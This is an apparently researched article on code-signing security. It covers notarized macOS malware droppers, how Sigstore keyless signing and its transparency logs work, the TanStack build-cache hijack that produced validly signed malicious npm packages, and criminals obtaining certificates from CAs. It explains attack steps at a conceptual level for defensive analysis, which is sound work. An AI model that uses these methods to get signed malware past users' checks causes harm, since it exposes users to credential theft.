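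Apple revoked the certificates on Friday 28 August, and spctl then reported that the notarization had been revoked. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac*, Apple also disabled the developer account. By Sunday the site was distributing a nearly identical payload, notarized under another developer's name. The new payload was timestamped that Friday, and Wardle thought the attackers had probably signed it after Apple's first response.

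### Notarized apps that fetch the malware later

Attackers have since found that they can leave the malware out of the upload. Most of the recent evidence comes from Jamf, which sells security software for Macs.

In July 2025, *Signed and stealing* (Xhaflaire, 2025) described a notarized program called Gmeet_updater.app, which posed as an updater for Google Meet. It became known as a case of Atomic Stealer, a common program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency, though Jamf thought it was probably a similar program, Odyssey. Earlier versions contained their malicious script, but this one downloaded it after launch. The program then asked for the user's Mac password and collected browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. If it found Ledger Live, a cryptocurrency app, it replaced the app with an unsigned copy that the attackers had modified. Jamf found at least three notarized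 samples with the same Team ID.

The MacSync dropper of December 2025 went further. (A dropper is a program whose job is to install other malware.) The attackers presented it as an installer for a messaging app and notarized it. Xhaflaire (2025), in *From ClickFix to code signed*, traced what happened after a user opened it:

1. It checked for an internet connection and stopped if there was none.
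2. It downloaded a script from the attackers' server.
3. It removed the quarantine flag from the script and made it executable.
4. It checked the script's file type and ran spctl on it.
5. It ran the script, which was the usual MacSync stealer, and then deleted it.

Apple had not revoked the app's CDHashes when Jamf analysed it. Some samples triggered only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many engines. After Jamf reported the Team ID, Apple revoked the certificate.

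Xhaflaire's *CrashStealer* (2026) describes malware with the same design, which Jamf found in July 2026. The dropper, Werkbit.app, had a stapled ticket and a hardened runtime, and its disk image was also signed, which is unusual for malware. iTnews' *Apple-notarised CrashStealer malware poses as macOS crash-reporting app* reports that the attackers had registered an Apple developer account to sign and notarize the dropper. It fetched a command from GitHub that led to a payload named after Apple's crash reporter, with the identifier com.apple.crashreporter. The dropper's script replaced the payload's signature with an ad hoc one. The attackers gave the download only to visitors with a meeting PIN, which probably kept it away from researchers.

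All three apps came with instructions to right-click and choose Open, the old way to bypass Gatekeeper, even though a notarized app doesn't need this step. That instruction in an installer is a warning sign, regardless of what spctl prints.

### Is notarization "security theatre"?

Johnson predicted this kind of attack in 2019. He argued, in a passage quoted in *The True and False Security Benefits of Mac App Notarization* (2019), that malware authors can submit a harmless app to Apple, wait for the ticket, and later have the app download a malicious update. The update needs no ticket because the updater deletes the update's quarantine flag. Johnson called the malware scan "security theater" that mostly punishes honest developers, who have to wait for Apple's answer and can't release anything when its service is down.

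At first he saw one benefit, because he thought a thief with a stolen signing key would also need the developer's Apple account to notarize anything. He withdrew this claim in December 2019 after learning that any account would work.

Defenders of notarization rely less on the scan than on the information Apple gains from it. The Eclectic Light Company's 2019 reply to Johnson focused on attackers who hijack legitimate apps, as happened with the video converter HandBrake. Without notarization, an attacker could buy a Developer ID on the black market, sign a doctored copy of an app and put it on the real download server. With notarization, the attacker also has to send the copy to Apple, which could notice a familiar app signed with an unfamiliar certificate. This argument was partly a guess about how Apple uses its data. The reply also assumed that Apple would have a record of every user who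 had run a bad build, but Apple says it never combines data from these checks with information about users or their devices.

The blog's 2024 article makes the stronger case for notarization. Notarization gives Apple a complete copy of a build and a record of its CDHash. Once somebody identifies the build as malicious, Apple can block it on every Mac that receives the revocation ticket. Apple could also issue a revocation ticket for an app it never notarized, but the attacker could easily escape the block by signing the app again, which would give it a new CDHash. If Macs require a notarization ticket, the new copy won't open normally until Apple has scanned it too. This benefit doesn't depend on the scan being good.

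But somebody has to identify the build as malware first. In *ChillyHell*, Saljooki and Zirnhelt (2025) found a backdoor that Apple had notarized in 2021 and that was still notarized in 2025. It had been publicly available on Dropbox throughout. The security firm Mandiant had described the malware family in a private report in 2023 and listed a sample with the same Team ID. Apple says it applies new malware signatures to software it has already notarized, and it presumably had a copy of the backdoor for four years. That copy didn't help until Jamf's researchers recognised the malware, after which Apple quickly revoked the certificates.

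Developer accounts, like certificates, are a weak deterrent because attackers can get more of them. The Shlayer group had a second developer identity ready within days. Apple's copy of a dropper doesn't include the payload, so revoking the dropper protects people who haven't opened it yet but doesn't by itself stop a stealer that is already running under an ad hoc signature.

The 2024 article claimed that notarization had been enough to discourage malware authors from abusing it. Cases since then make that claim hard to maintain, and Jamf now describes signed and notarized malware as a growing trend. There is some evidence that the restrictions do hinder attackers. *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, reports the security firm Sophos's view that MacSync's makers had moved from ordinary programs to scripts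 because macOS and security tools were blocking the programs more effectively. Those scripts reach victims through web pages that tell them to paste a command into the Terminal. Duncan (2026), in *Atomic MacOS (AMOS) stealer infection*, found Atomic Stealer spreading this way in July 2026. Because no downloaded app is involved, Gatekeeper has no notarization ticket to check.

Johnson has also softened his position. In December 2025 he first claimed that the MacSync case vindicated him, but in an update on 30 December, quoted in *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025), he suggested that Apple may have had a narrower purpose for notarization. The XcodeGhost attack in 2015 had spread malware through honest developers without their knowledge. A scan before release could catch malware in such cases because the developers aren't trying to hide anything. Johnson still doubted that this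 benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

Apple's notarization scan seems to be a useful check on honest developers but a poor barrier to someone who has planned around it. It is hard to say how poor, because the known failures are all malware that Apple notarized, and the malware it refused never turns up with a ticket.

### Blocking by behaviour

Apple is now adding a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the malicious file. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) describes XProtect 5354, an update from August 2026. Since 2009 XProtect's scanner had compared files with known patterns. A separate behavioural service, added in macOS Ventura, watched for suspicious actions, such as a program opening a browser's data folder, but only reported them to Apple. The update's new rules are designed to block unauthorised apps from opening certain folders.

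The rules identify authorised apps by Team ID and signing identifier, starting with a list of eight apps. The blog describes this as an implicit admission that notarization has limits. Gatekeeper accepts any developer with a certificate and a ticket, while the new rules use the signature to identify the particular developers whose apps may open the data. The payloads in the CrashStealer case could not qualify, because an ad hoc signature has no Team ID. The later-stage app in a new MacSync campaign that Kaspersky found in September 2026 could not qualify either. According to Help Net Security's *MacSync info-stealing malware hides malicious commands in an iCloud calendar* (2026), the first app removed its own quarantine flag and fetched commands that installed the later one, which had an ad hoc signature.

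Stealers that run as scripts may be harder to stop this way, since the program that runs the script is usually Apple's own. The rules were not yet in force in August 2026 and, according to the blog, would probably work only on macOS 27, which doesn't support Intel Macs.

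## Checking a release signed through Sigstore

Apple and the commercial CAs link a signature to a paid account or a registered company, which suits few volunteer projects. Most open-source code reaches its users through public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and developers' tools install it from there automatically. For years, maintainers who wanted to sign a package had to look after a long-lived key themselves. They usually used PGP, in which signers make their own key pairs and publish the public keys without a CA. Sigstore, a free signing service released in 2021, removes the need to look after a long-lived key. Publishers can use it for model weights as well as code.

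### What happened to long-lived keys

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how often publishers signed their work and how often the signatures verified. They sampled packages with at least five versions, and their figures for 2023 were:

| Registry | What it distributes | Signed | Signatures that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
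| Docker Hub | Container images (programs packed with everything they need to run) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Only Maven Central requires signatures, and it has done so since 2005. Multiplying its two percentages gives the share of its files that had a signature a user could verify, about 71%. On PyPI the share was about one in a thousand.

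On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the failures involved the public key. The researchers searched four public key servers but could not find the key for 23.4% of PyPI's signatures, and the owners had revoked the keys behind another 18.5%. On Maven Central the most common fault was an expired key (15.0%). Some of those signatures were presumably good when the maintainer made them, but a verifier using PGP has no definitive way to tell. Others were never good, since 16.8% of the Maven files whose key had expired had a signature created after the expiry date.

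Registry policy changed how much people signed. PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing in March 2018, and signing fell. Docker Hub made details about images more visible in September 2019, and signing rose. The SolarWinds supply chain attack of December 2020 had no discernible effect on signing at any registry, and a break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 had little effect there. Docker's signing tool produced only correct signatures, but few people used it. Once a package had one signed release, its later releases were far more likely to be signed, about 40 times as likely outside Maven Central.

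This was not a controlled experiment. It assumes that maintainers on the four registries behave alike, which is doubtful when one is a company shipping Java libraries and another is a student sharing a model. The fall on PyPI is better evidence because it compares PyPI with itself over time. But the same test found a small change at Docker Hub after PyPI's decision, which is very unlikely to have caused it, so the smaller effects deserve caution.

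PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023 and now accepts attestations, which are signed claims about a file that publishers make through Sigstore. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) counts more than 270,000 uploads with attestations. That is still a small share of uploads, since Schorlemmer and colleagues counted 2.75 million new files on PyPI in 2023 alone.

### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

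Sigstore avoids lost and expired keys by not keeping any. Sigstore calls this keyless signing, although the process does use a key, once. When a developer or an automated build signs a release with Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, these steps follow:

1. **Key pair.** Cosign creates a new key pair in the computer's memory and never writes the signing key to disk.
2. **Login.** The developer logs in with Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The login service returns a token in a format called OpenID Connect (OIDC), which is a signed statement of who has logged in. An automated build gets its token from the platform it runs on. The token has to name Sigstore as its intended recipient.
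3. **Certificate.** Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in it. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. **Signature.** Cosign computes the file's digest and signs it.
5. **Log entry.** Cosign sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a transparency log, which adds them to a public record and returns a proof of entry.
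6. **Disposal.** Cosign discards the signing key.

The publisher distributes the file with a small bundle that holds the signature, the certificate and the proof.

Fulcio does much less checking than a commercial CA and asks for no company documents. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted login service as sufficient proof of identity, so a certificate shows that someone controlled an account but not who that person is. Because login services can also be hacked, Fulcio has to publish every certificate in a second public log, and Sigstore's tools must reject any certificate that isn't there.

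### How an expired certificate can still count

Suppose that a publisher signs a release at noon and a user downloads it a year later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Fulcio issues the certificate |
| 12:00:05 | Rekor logs the signature |
| 12:10:00 | The certificate expires |
| One year later | The user verifies the file |

The user's computer checks the digest, the signature and the certificate chain much as Windows does, but the chain ends at Fulcio's root. It then uses the logged time in place of Authenticode's trusted timestamp. The logged time, 12:00:05, falls within the certificate's validity period of 12:00:00 to 12:10:00, so the computer accepts the file.

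Suppose a thief recovers the signing key from a copy of the computer's memory at 12:30. He can sign malware with it, but Rekor will log that signature after 12:10 and verifiers will reject it. With an ordinary certificate he might have years to use the key, unless the CA found out and revoked the certificate. Fulcio's short certificates are meant to replace revocation, but Sigstore has no comparable way to withdraw a malicious signature made within the ten minutes, so the registry has to remove the file or users have to block it.

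All this depends on the logged time being accurate. Rekor computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on up to a single top digest, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing or removing an old entry, or inserting a new one among the old, would change the top digest. To check that an entry is one of eight, a verifier needs only three other digests, one for each level of the tree, and the proof stays short as the log grows. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months. For a tree of that size, 26 digests are enough.

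The tree makes it hard to rewrite old entries but doesn't prove that Rekor's clock was right when it added a new one. Sigstore acknowledges that Rekor's operator could forge a timestamp much more easily over short periods.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that no longer issues signed timestamps. Signing tools now get the time from a separate timestamp authority, either the public one Sigstore runs or another the publisher chooses. In the example, 12:00:05 would come from the timestamp authority, and the log entry would follow a few seconds later because the new log adds entries in batches. Forging the time would then require the authority's cooperation, which mainly helps publishers who choose an authority that Sigstore doesn't run.

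Version 2 is also cheaper to run. The first public v2 log dates from October 2025. Sigstore plans to open a new log periodically, each at its own address, and freeze the previous one. Sigstore will keep the original log running alongside these and give a year's notice before freezing it. Old verification tools can't read the new entries, so Sigstore advises organisations to update their verification tools before their signing tools.

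### Where the verifier's own keys come from

The user's computer needs Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key before it can check anything. Windows and macOS come with their trust roots, but Sigstore has to deliver its own, and replace it when keys change, without letting an attacker substitute another. It uses The Update Framework (TUF), a set of rules for distributing files safely even if someone breaks into the server. Nesbitt explains that TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own key or keys:

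- **Root** states which keys are valid for the other roles. Its keys stay offline.
- **Targets** lists the files and their digests. For Sigstore, these files include Fulcio's root certificate.
- **Snapshot** states which version of the lists is current.
- **Timestamp** signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is fresh.

Only the timestamp key has to be online all the time, so it is the easiest to steal. A thief can use it to certify that the existing lists are current, but not to add a file, change a digest or approve a new key. He can't send users back to an old list either, because their tools reject lower version numbers. If he blocks all new information, the last timestamp expires and the tools detect this.

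An attacker would need the targets key to replace Fulcio's root certificate with his own, and several of the root keys to change which keys are trusted. Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's root keys, and the project replaces them in rotation. The user's first copy of the root usually comes with the signing tool, so these safeguards don't protect a user who installs a fake copy of Cosign.

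### Which identity to accept

A signature that passes every check so far shows only that some account signed the file. The verifier still has to decide which identity to accept and which issuer (the login service that confirmed the identity) to accept it from.

Suppose that Marrowby Software, the invented firm, also publishes an open-source tool called notes. GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts on GitHub's machines, builds and signs each release. The script is called a workflow, and Fulcio's certificate names it instead of a person:

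`github.com/marrowby/notes/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`

This gives the account (marrowby), the repository (notes), the workflow file (release.yml) and the branch, or line of development, from which the workflow ran (main). The issuer is `token.actions.githubusercontent.com`, GitHub's token service. In the certificate, each of the two begins with the usual https prefix. The user passes both to Cosign:

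`cosign verify-blob --bundle notes.sigstore.json --certificate-identity IDENTITY --certificate-oidc-issuer ISSUER notes.tar.gz`

A looser policy lets in more signers than the user probably intends:

| What the policy accepts | Who could sign a file that passes |
|---|---|
| Any identity | Anyone with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account |
| The right identity from any issuer | Anyone to whom another accepted login service wrongly grants that identity |
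| Anything under `github.com/marrowby/` | Anyone who can change a workflow in any of the firm's repositories, including a forgotten test project |
| release.yml on any branch | Anyone who can add a branch to the notes repository, where he can rewrite release.yml without review |
| The exact identity and issuer | Whoever controls what the release workflow on the main branch does |

Many projects release from a new version tag each time, so the end of the identity changes and users have to match it with a pattern. A small mistake in the pattern can let through someone else's signature. For example, a pattern that accepts anything beginning with `github.com/marrowby`, without the slash after the name, also accepts identities from an account called marrowby-apps, which anybody could register.

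The software that applies the policy can also be wrong. Corgea describes a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-48815, in Sigstore's JavaScript library, sigstore-js. Fulcio's certificates contain extra fields about the build, and many organisations require particular values in these fields as well as the right issuer and identity. The library could skip the checks on these fields and still report success.

### A valid signature from a hijacked build

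An exact policy stops impostors. It does not help if an attacker gets the real workflow to do the signing. On 11 May 2026, attackers did this to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries that developers download millions of times a week. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. They did not change TanStack's release workflow or steal an npm password. SLSA (2026), a project that sets levels of security for software builds, traced the attack:

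1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from his own copy of the repository. A workflow that measured the size of the code ran his proposal with the main repository's privileges.
2. His code planted altered files in the cache, where GitHub Actions keeps downloaded components between runs to save time.
3. The release workflow later loaded the altered files from the cache.
4. The attacker's code, now running inside the release workflow, read the OIDC token from the machine's memory. It used the token to publish to npm and to sign through Sigstore.

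The packages carried provenance attestations, which record where and how someone built a file. Each attestation listed the right repository, the right workflow and the main branch, and was accurate because the release workflow had run. A user with the strictest policy in the table above would have accepted the packages.

The malware ran as soon as a developer installed a package. It collected passwords and keys for cloud services and GitHub, then published infected versions of packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Each infected package loaded part of its code from an address that appeared to be in TanStack's own repository. The code was in the attacker's copy of the repository, but GitHub serves the contents of every copy through the original's address. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain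 ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage at Grafana Labs stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' systems.

Kurmi (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, described the packages as having valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA says npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot plant files in another's cache or reach the platform's signing secrets, and the TanStack build met neither requirement. SLSA has an interest in defending its levels, but these requirements are explicit, and a system that met them would have blocked the route through the cache. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 involves handing the build to a shared workflow, so users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

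Isolation does not help if the malicious code is in the source. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account on 1 June 2026. The attacker pushed code into several repositories without review and triggered their workflows, which published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance. Those packages had about 80,000 weekly downloads in total. The case also shows the danger of accepting releases from any repository in an organisation, since one stolen account reached several. Requiring a specific branch would have helped only if the malicious workflows ran from a different one.

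Provenance still helps against lookalike packages, because an attacker who registers one can't produce a record that names the real repository. To catch hijacked builds, SLSA suggests further evidence, such as a signed record that someone reviewed the source code. Independent parties can also rebuild the package on their own machines. If the same source always produces the same file, a poisoned build will differ from theirs. After another wave of attacks with stolen tokens on 19 May, VentureBeat (2026) recommended that a second person approve each release of a package with more than 10,000 weekly downloads. That seems the most direct remedy, since a thief with one token or account could no longer publish alone, though it would slow down projects with a single maintainer.

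### Who watches the log

Rekor logs a hijacked build's signature just as it logs any other, so the entry protects users only if someone looks at it. According to Sigstore, an entry in the log means the signer will be watching for unexpected uses of her identity. In practice she has to arrange this herself, because Fulcio does not monitor its certificate log for signers.

The usual tool for monitoring the log is rekor-monitor, which maintainers can run on their own computers or as a GitHub Actions workflow, according to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*. It checks that nobody has rewritten the log, searches for chosen identities, and sends a notice when it finds one. pkg.go.dev's *rekor-monitor* (2024) recommends running it every hour. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the support for Rekor v2 that the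 company added with OpenSSF funding. Outsiders can also search a public copy of the log that OpenSSF announced on BigQuery, Google's data service. Such copies matter more now because Rekor v2 dropped the log's own search index, which Sigstore plans to replace with a separate service.

Monitoring the log works best against a thief who steals a maintainer's login and signs from his own computer, because an entry appears under her name when she signed nothing. It also exposes certificates that Fulcio should never have issued. A hijacked workflow is harder to spot because its entries look like those of any other release. The TanStack maintainers might still have noticed 84 new versions in one evening in May, since OSV dates the last good version of most affected packages to 15 March.

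The workflow runs gave a clearer sign of the attack than the log did. Both runs that published the malicious versions failed, because TanStack's tests caught a problem after the stolen token had published the packages. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but the standard tools don't check whether a run succeeded. OSV credits an outside researcher with the first public disclosure, and Kurmi credits StepSecurity's automated package scanner with detecting the attack. An hourly log check could have come too late for anyone who installed the packages in the first few minutes.

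### What practitioners say about using it

Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners about their signing tools, 13 of them from organisations that used Sigstore. The interviewees barely mentioned witnessing, in which outside parties confirm that a log has only grown, or monitoring the logs, which one described as a burden. Several came through the steering committee of in-toto, a related security project, and some worked at companies whose early staff had helped to build Sigstore. If people this close to the project rarely talk about monitoring, ordinary maintainers probably do little of it.

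Respondents most liked how easy Sigstore is to use, which eight of them mentioned. One described a single command to sign and another to verify. Others liked the short-lived keys and being able to sign as a GitHub or Google account instead of distributing a public key. Six had moved to Sigstore from no signing at all. Because the group was small and close to the project, these answers are better evidence of why people like Sigstore than of how many do.

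The complaints were mostly about large companies' needs. Four interviewees had run into the public service's rate limits on signing, and six found the documentation lacking. Companies can run private copies of Sigstore, but only two interviewees had managed to set one up.

The log was both an attraction and an obstacle. Five interviewees worried that entries in a public log could reveal details of a company's unreleased software. Others had to verify files on machines with no internet connection. One said his company had little reason to use Rekor if it couldn't prove, without contacting Rekor, that a signature was in the log. The proof of entry in the bundle should solve that problem, as long as the publisher keeps it with the file. An offline machine can check the proof, but it still needs the trust root, and someone has to copy over a new one when Sigstore's keys change.

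## Deciding whether the named publisher is the real maker

A Sigstore certificate names an account or a build workflow. A commercial CA ties the signing key to a legal entity, which is more informative for the recipient, as long as the CA issued the certificate to the right party. In three cases that came to light in 2026, the wrong party received the certificate. The files passed every signature check and nobody had stolen a publisher's signing key, but the names in the certificates did not show who had made the files.

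### What a CA checks

The CA/Browser Forum sets the minimum checks. The current edition, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), dates from 16 June 2026 and treats ordinary and EV certificates differently:

| What the CA checks | Ordinary certificate for an organisation | EV certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | A government record, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone such as an accountant | The registration agency's own record, or a checked letter from a professional |
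| Address | Any of the same sources, or a utility bill or bank statement | A place where the company does business, not a mail drop |
| Business activity | No separate check | Three years of existence, a listing in a suitable database, or a bank account |
| People | The applicant's authority, plus proof of identity if the company is under three years old | The names and authority of those who request, approve and sign for the certificate |
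| Trade name, if included | The right to use it, for which a utility bill can be enough | A current registration with the government |

For an EV certificate, the CA must also find a telephone number, email address or postal address linked to the company in records, and get a reply through it. This should stop an impostor who has only copied a company's details from a public register.

The EV checks are stricter, but a new company can pass them. It can prove its business activity with a bank account instead of three years of trading, and one person can fill several of the required roles. The rules require a face-to-face identity check mainly for unincorporated businesses, such as partnerships and sole traders. They don't require the CA to check whether the company writes software.

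Under the rules, certificates "do not identify a particular software object", only its publisher. A CA can look up a company in a government register, but no comparable register records who makes which program. One certificate also covers everything the company signs with it while it is valid, including products that did not exist when the CA issued it. An EV certificate can't include a web domain, so the recipient can't match it to the download site.

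Since 1 June 2023, the CA has also had to make sure that the publisher generates, stores and uses the signing key in a hardware module, a device that signs without releasing the key. The publisher can instead use a signing service that protects the key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum validity from 39 months to 460 days, about fifteen months, for certificates issued from 1 March 2026.

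Hardware modules make keys harder to steal, and shorter validity limits how long anyone can use a single certificate. But hardware modules don't help if a CA gives a certificate to an impostor, because they protect the impostor's key just as well.

### Fox Tempest

Microsoft, which makes Windows, is also a CA. Its Artifact Signing service (previously Azure Trusted Signing) lets publishers sign files with short-lived certificates that Microsoft issues. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), published on 19 May, describes a criminal group that had used this service to sign other criminals' malware since at least May 2025. The group, which Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, set up hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and created over a thousand certificates, each valid for 72 hours.

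Applicants for Artifact Signing have to pass an identity check, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely did so with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. This undermines the argument that signing makes publishers accountable, because the certificate would lead investigators to a victim of identity theft.

Customers filled in a form written in Russian and English and paid thousands of dollars. The more expensive plans put them higher in the queue. At first they uploaded their malware to signspace.cloud and got it back signed. From February 2026 the group instead gave them access to virtual machines with a signing script already installed.

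Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group, became a customer as early as June 2025. It bought advertisements that directed people who were searching for Microsoft Teams to fake download pages, where they received a file called MSTeamsSetup.exe. The file installed a backdoor called Oyster, and in some cases the group then deployed Rhysida ransomware.

Microsoft published one of these certificates as an example. It was valid from 19 to 22 February 2026, and its issuer was "Microsoft ID Verified CS EOC CA 01". On a fake Teams installer, a hurried reader could mistake that name for evidence that Microsoft signed the file. The publisher's name is in the "Issued to" field, and the "Issued by" field shows only which CA issued the certificate.

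Certificates that last three days are still useful to criminals because timestamped signatures remain valid after the certificates expire. The group kept getting new certificates, on average about three a day over the year. In May 2026 Microsoft shut down the group's website and disrupted its virtual machines. It has also revoked over a thousand certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) adds that the company removed fraudulent accounts and strengthened its verification, and that the group tried to move its customers to another signing service.

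### TrustConnect

*(Don't) TrustConnect*, a report by the security firm Proofpoint, describes malware that posed as a remote-support tool, the kind that IT departments use to manage staff computers. The makers of TrustConnect rented it to other criminals for 300 US dollars a month. They obtained an EV certificate in the name of a business they had invented.

The maker registered the domain trustconnectsoftware.com on 12 January 2026 and built a business website there, with invented customer statistics and product documentation. Proofpoint suspects that a language model wrote the site. The EV certificate was issued to "TrustConnect Software PTY LTD", supposedly based in Alexandra, South Africa, and was valid from 27 January, 15 days later. Proofpoint says the maker used the website as a front to buy the certificate. Proofpoint does not name the CA or describe the evidence the CA accepted.

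Proofpoint says an EV certificate costs thousands of dollars. Ten subscribers paying 300 dollars a month would cover a 3,000-dollar certificate in their first month, so the price was not much of a deterrent.

Subscribers could download ready-made installers that imitated Zoom, Teams, Adobe Reader, Google Meet and others, each with that brand's icon and file details. One campaign sent invitations to bid for contracts, with a link to MsTeams.exe. The copy that Proofpoint retrieved on 30 January had a valid EV signature from TrustConnect Software PTY LTD.

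Proofpoint and The Cert Graveyard, a group of researchers who report abused certificates, got the certificate revoked on 6 February. The CA did not backdate the revocation, so files the maker had signed earlier remained valid and, according to Windows Report's *Hackers Abused Legit Certificates to Sneak Into Work PCs*, could still look valid to Windows. The maker closed public registration the day the certificate was revoked, but existing customers could keep sending out their signed files. By the time Proofpoint published its report, the maker was testing a successor called DocConnect.

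### DigiCert

After DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, approved its customers' applications for certificates, an attacker collected the certificates in the customers' place.

According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) and SecurityWeek, the attack took place in these steps:

1. On 2 April 2026 the attacker contacted DigiCert's support staff through the customer chat and sent a ZIP file that he claimed was a screenshot. It contained a program in the format Windows uses for screensavers.
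2. The program infected two support computers. DigiCert found one on 3 April but did not find the other until 14 April, because its security software was not installed on that machine.
3. The attacker entered the support portal, where staff can view a customer's account as the customer sees it. He could not place or manage orders, but he could read the initialization codes for EV certificates that DigiCert had approved and not yet delivered.
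4. He used the codes to collect the certificates. A code and an approved order were all he needed.

Criminals then used the certificates to sign Zhong Stealer, malware linked to cryptocurrency theft. The rule on hardware keys did not prevent this, presumably because the attacker was setting up new certificates with his own keys. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from staff who view a customer's account. It admitted that it had not considered what someone could do with a hijacked support account, and said it was lucky that an outside researcher had reported the misuse, which helped it find the second computer.

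DigiCert revoked 60 certificates but tied only 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert's own investigation identified the other 16. It revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. If its search was complete, the attacker obtained between 27 and 60. A brief statement by DigiCert (2026) refers only to "a limited number". In July 2026 The Hacker News, reporting on an analysis by the security firm Expel, still gave the figures 60 and 27. It attributed the attack to a Chinese cybercrime group and added that some of the certificates came from CAs with other brand names, GoGetSSL and Verokey.

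### How criminals have obtained certificates since 2015

Ten years ago, code signing abuse mostly involved what the industry calls "potentially unwanted programs" (PUP), such as adware and installers that add extra software. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias and colleagues, 2015) studied signed programs of this kind. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that malware made up only 5% to 12% of abuse cases at that time.

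Publishers of unwanted programs usually didn't hide who they were. They could apply for certificates in their own names, and the publisher shown in the Windows prompt was often the real one. Kotzias and colleagues also found that one publisher might hold several certificates under slightly different names, which they detected by counting the characters that differed between names.

Malware authors want to hide their identity. Kim and colleagues found that malware signed between 2003 and 2014 mostly used keys stolen from honest publishers. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, investigated whether this was still true in 2017. They searched 28 forums, 6 link directories and 4 general marketplaces without contacting any sellers, and found four leading vendors of certificates. One opened an online shop that displayed its stock, which the researchers recorded every five minutes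 for 104 days.

The shop sold 41 ordinary certificates in that time, 29 at 350 dollars and 12 at 500, for a total of 16,150 dollars. EV certificates cost 2,500 to 3,000 dollars, at least five times as much, and came by post on USB devices. The price difference suggests the stricter checks made EV certificates harder to obtain. All four vendors claimed their certificates came fresh from a CA and that each went to a single customer. One offered customers a choice of publisher names.

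To test the claim that the certificates were new, Kozák and colleagues collected 14,221 correctly signed malware files from VirusTotal and extracted 1,163 certificates. For 603 of these, at least one file had a trusted timestamp that dated the abuse. About 45% were used to sign malware within a month of issue. A thief could steal a key at any point in a certificate's life, so abuse of stolen certificates should not cluster soon after issue. The researchers concluded that CAs had issued most of the certificates directly to criminals.

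They also found five certificates in the malware that had probably come from the shop. All five named British companies, as the vendor had promised, and the CA had issued each on a day when the shop restocked. The shop restocked on only 9 of the 104 days, so the probability of five matches by chance is (9/104)^5, or about 0.0005%. This assumes that CAs issue certificates equally often every day. If the CA and the shop both closed at weekends, the probability would be about five times as high, but still tiny.

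The five companies were young, and some were only about a month old when they received their certificates. Kozák and colleagues found no evidence that software was the companies' main business, and could not tell whether the sellers had set them up or impersonated real companies. A CA must now check the applicant's own identity if the company is under three years old. This would make it harder to get certificates this way, but sellers could evade the check with stolen personal identities, like those Fox Tempest probably used.

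The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues is much larger, covering 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them signed after 2017, and 43,286 certificates. About 1.3 million of the files were malware, and 82% of those had broken or copied signatures, which Windows does not accept as valid. The more serious group was the 228,206 files signed with 11,797 certificates from recognised CAs.

Zhao and colleagues tried to establish how the criminals had obtained these 11,797 certificates, working mainly from the reasons CAs gave for revoking them. They attributed 238 to stolen keys, 184 to stolen identities and 114 to invented identities. More than half of the cases they could classify therefore involved deceiving a CA, which fits the 2018 findings. But they could classify only about 5% of the certificates, all from CAs that publish reasons, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

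The distinction between stolen and invented identities is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues counted an identity as stolen if the company appeared in a public database of registered companies, and as invented if it did not. If a criminal properly registered a shell company, its identity would be counted as stolen.

Fox Tempest signed malware for its customers. Kozák and colleagues looked for such services, which earlier reports had described, but all the vendors they found in 2017 sold certificates instead. The hardware rule may have encouraged the change, because a vendor who can't email a key can still sign a customer's file remotely. Fox Tempest also created more than 80 certificates a month, while the shop sold about 12, though Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only three days, so each covered far less signing.

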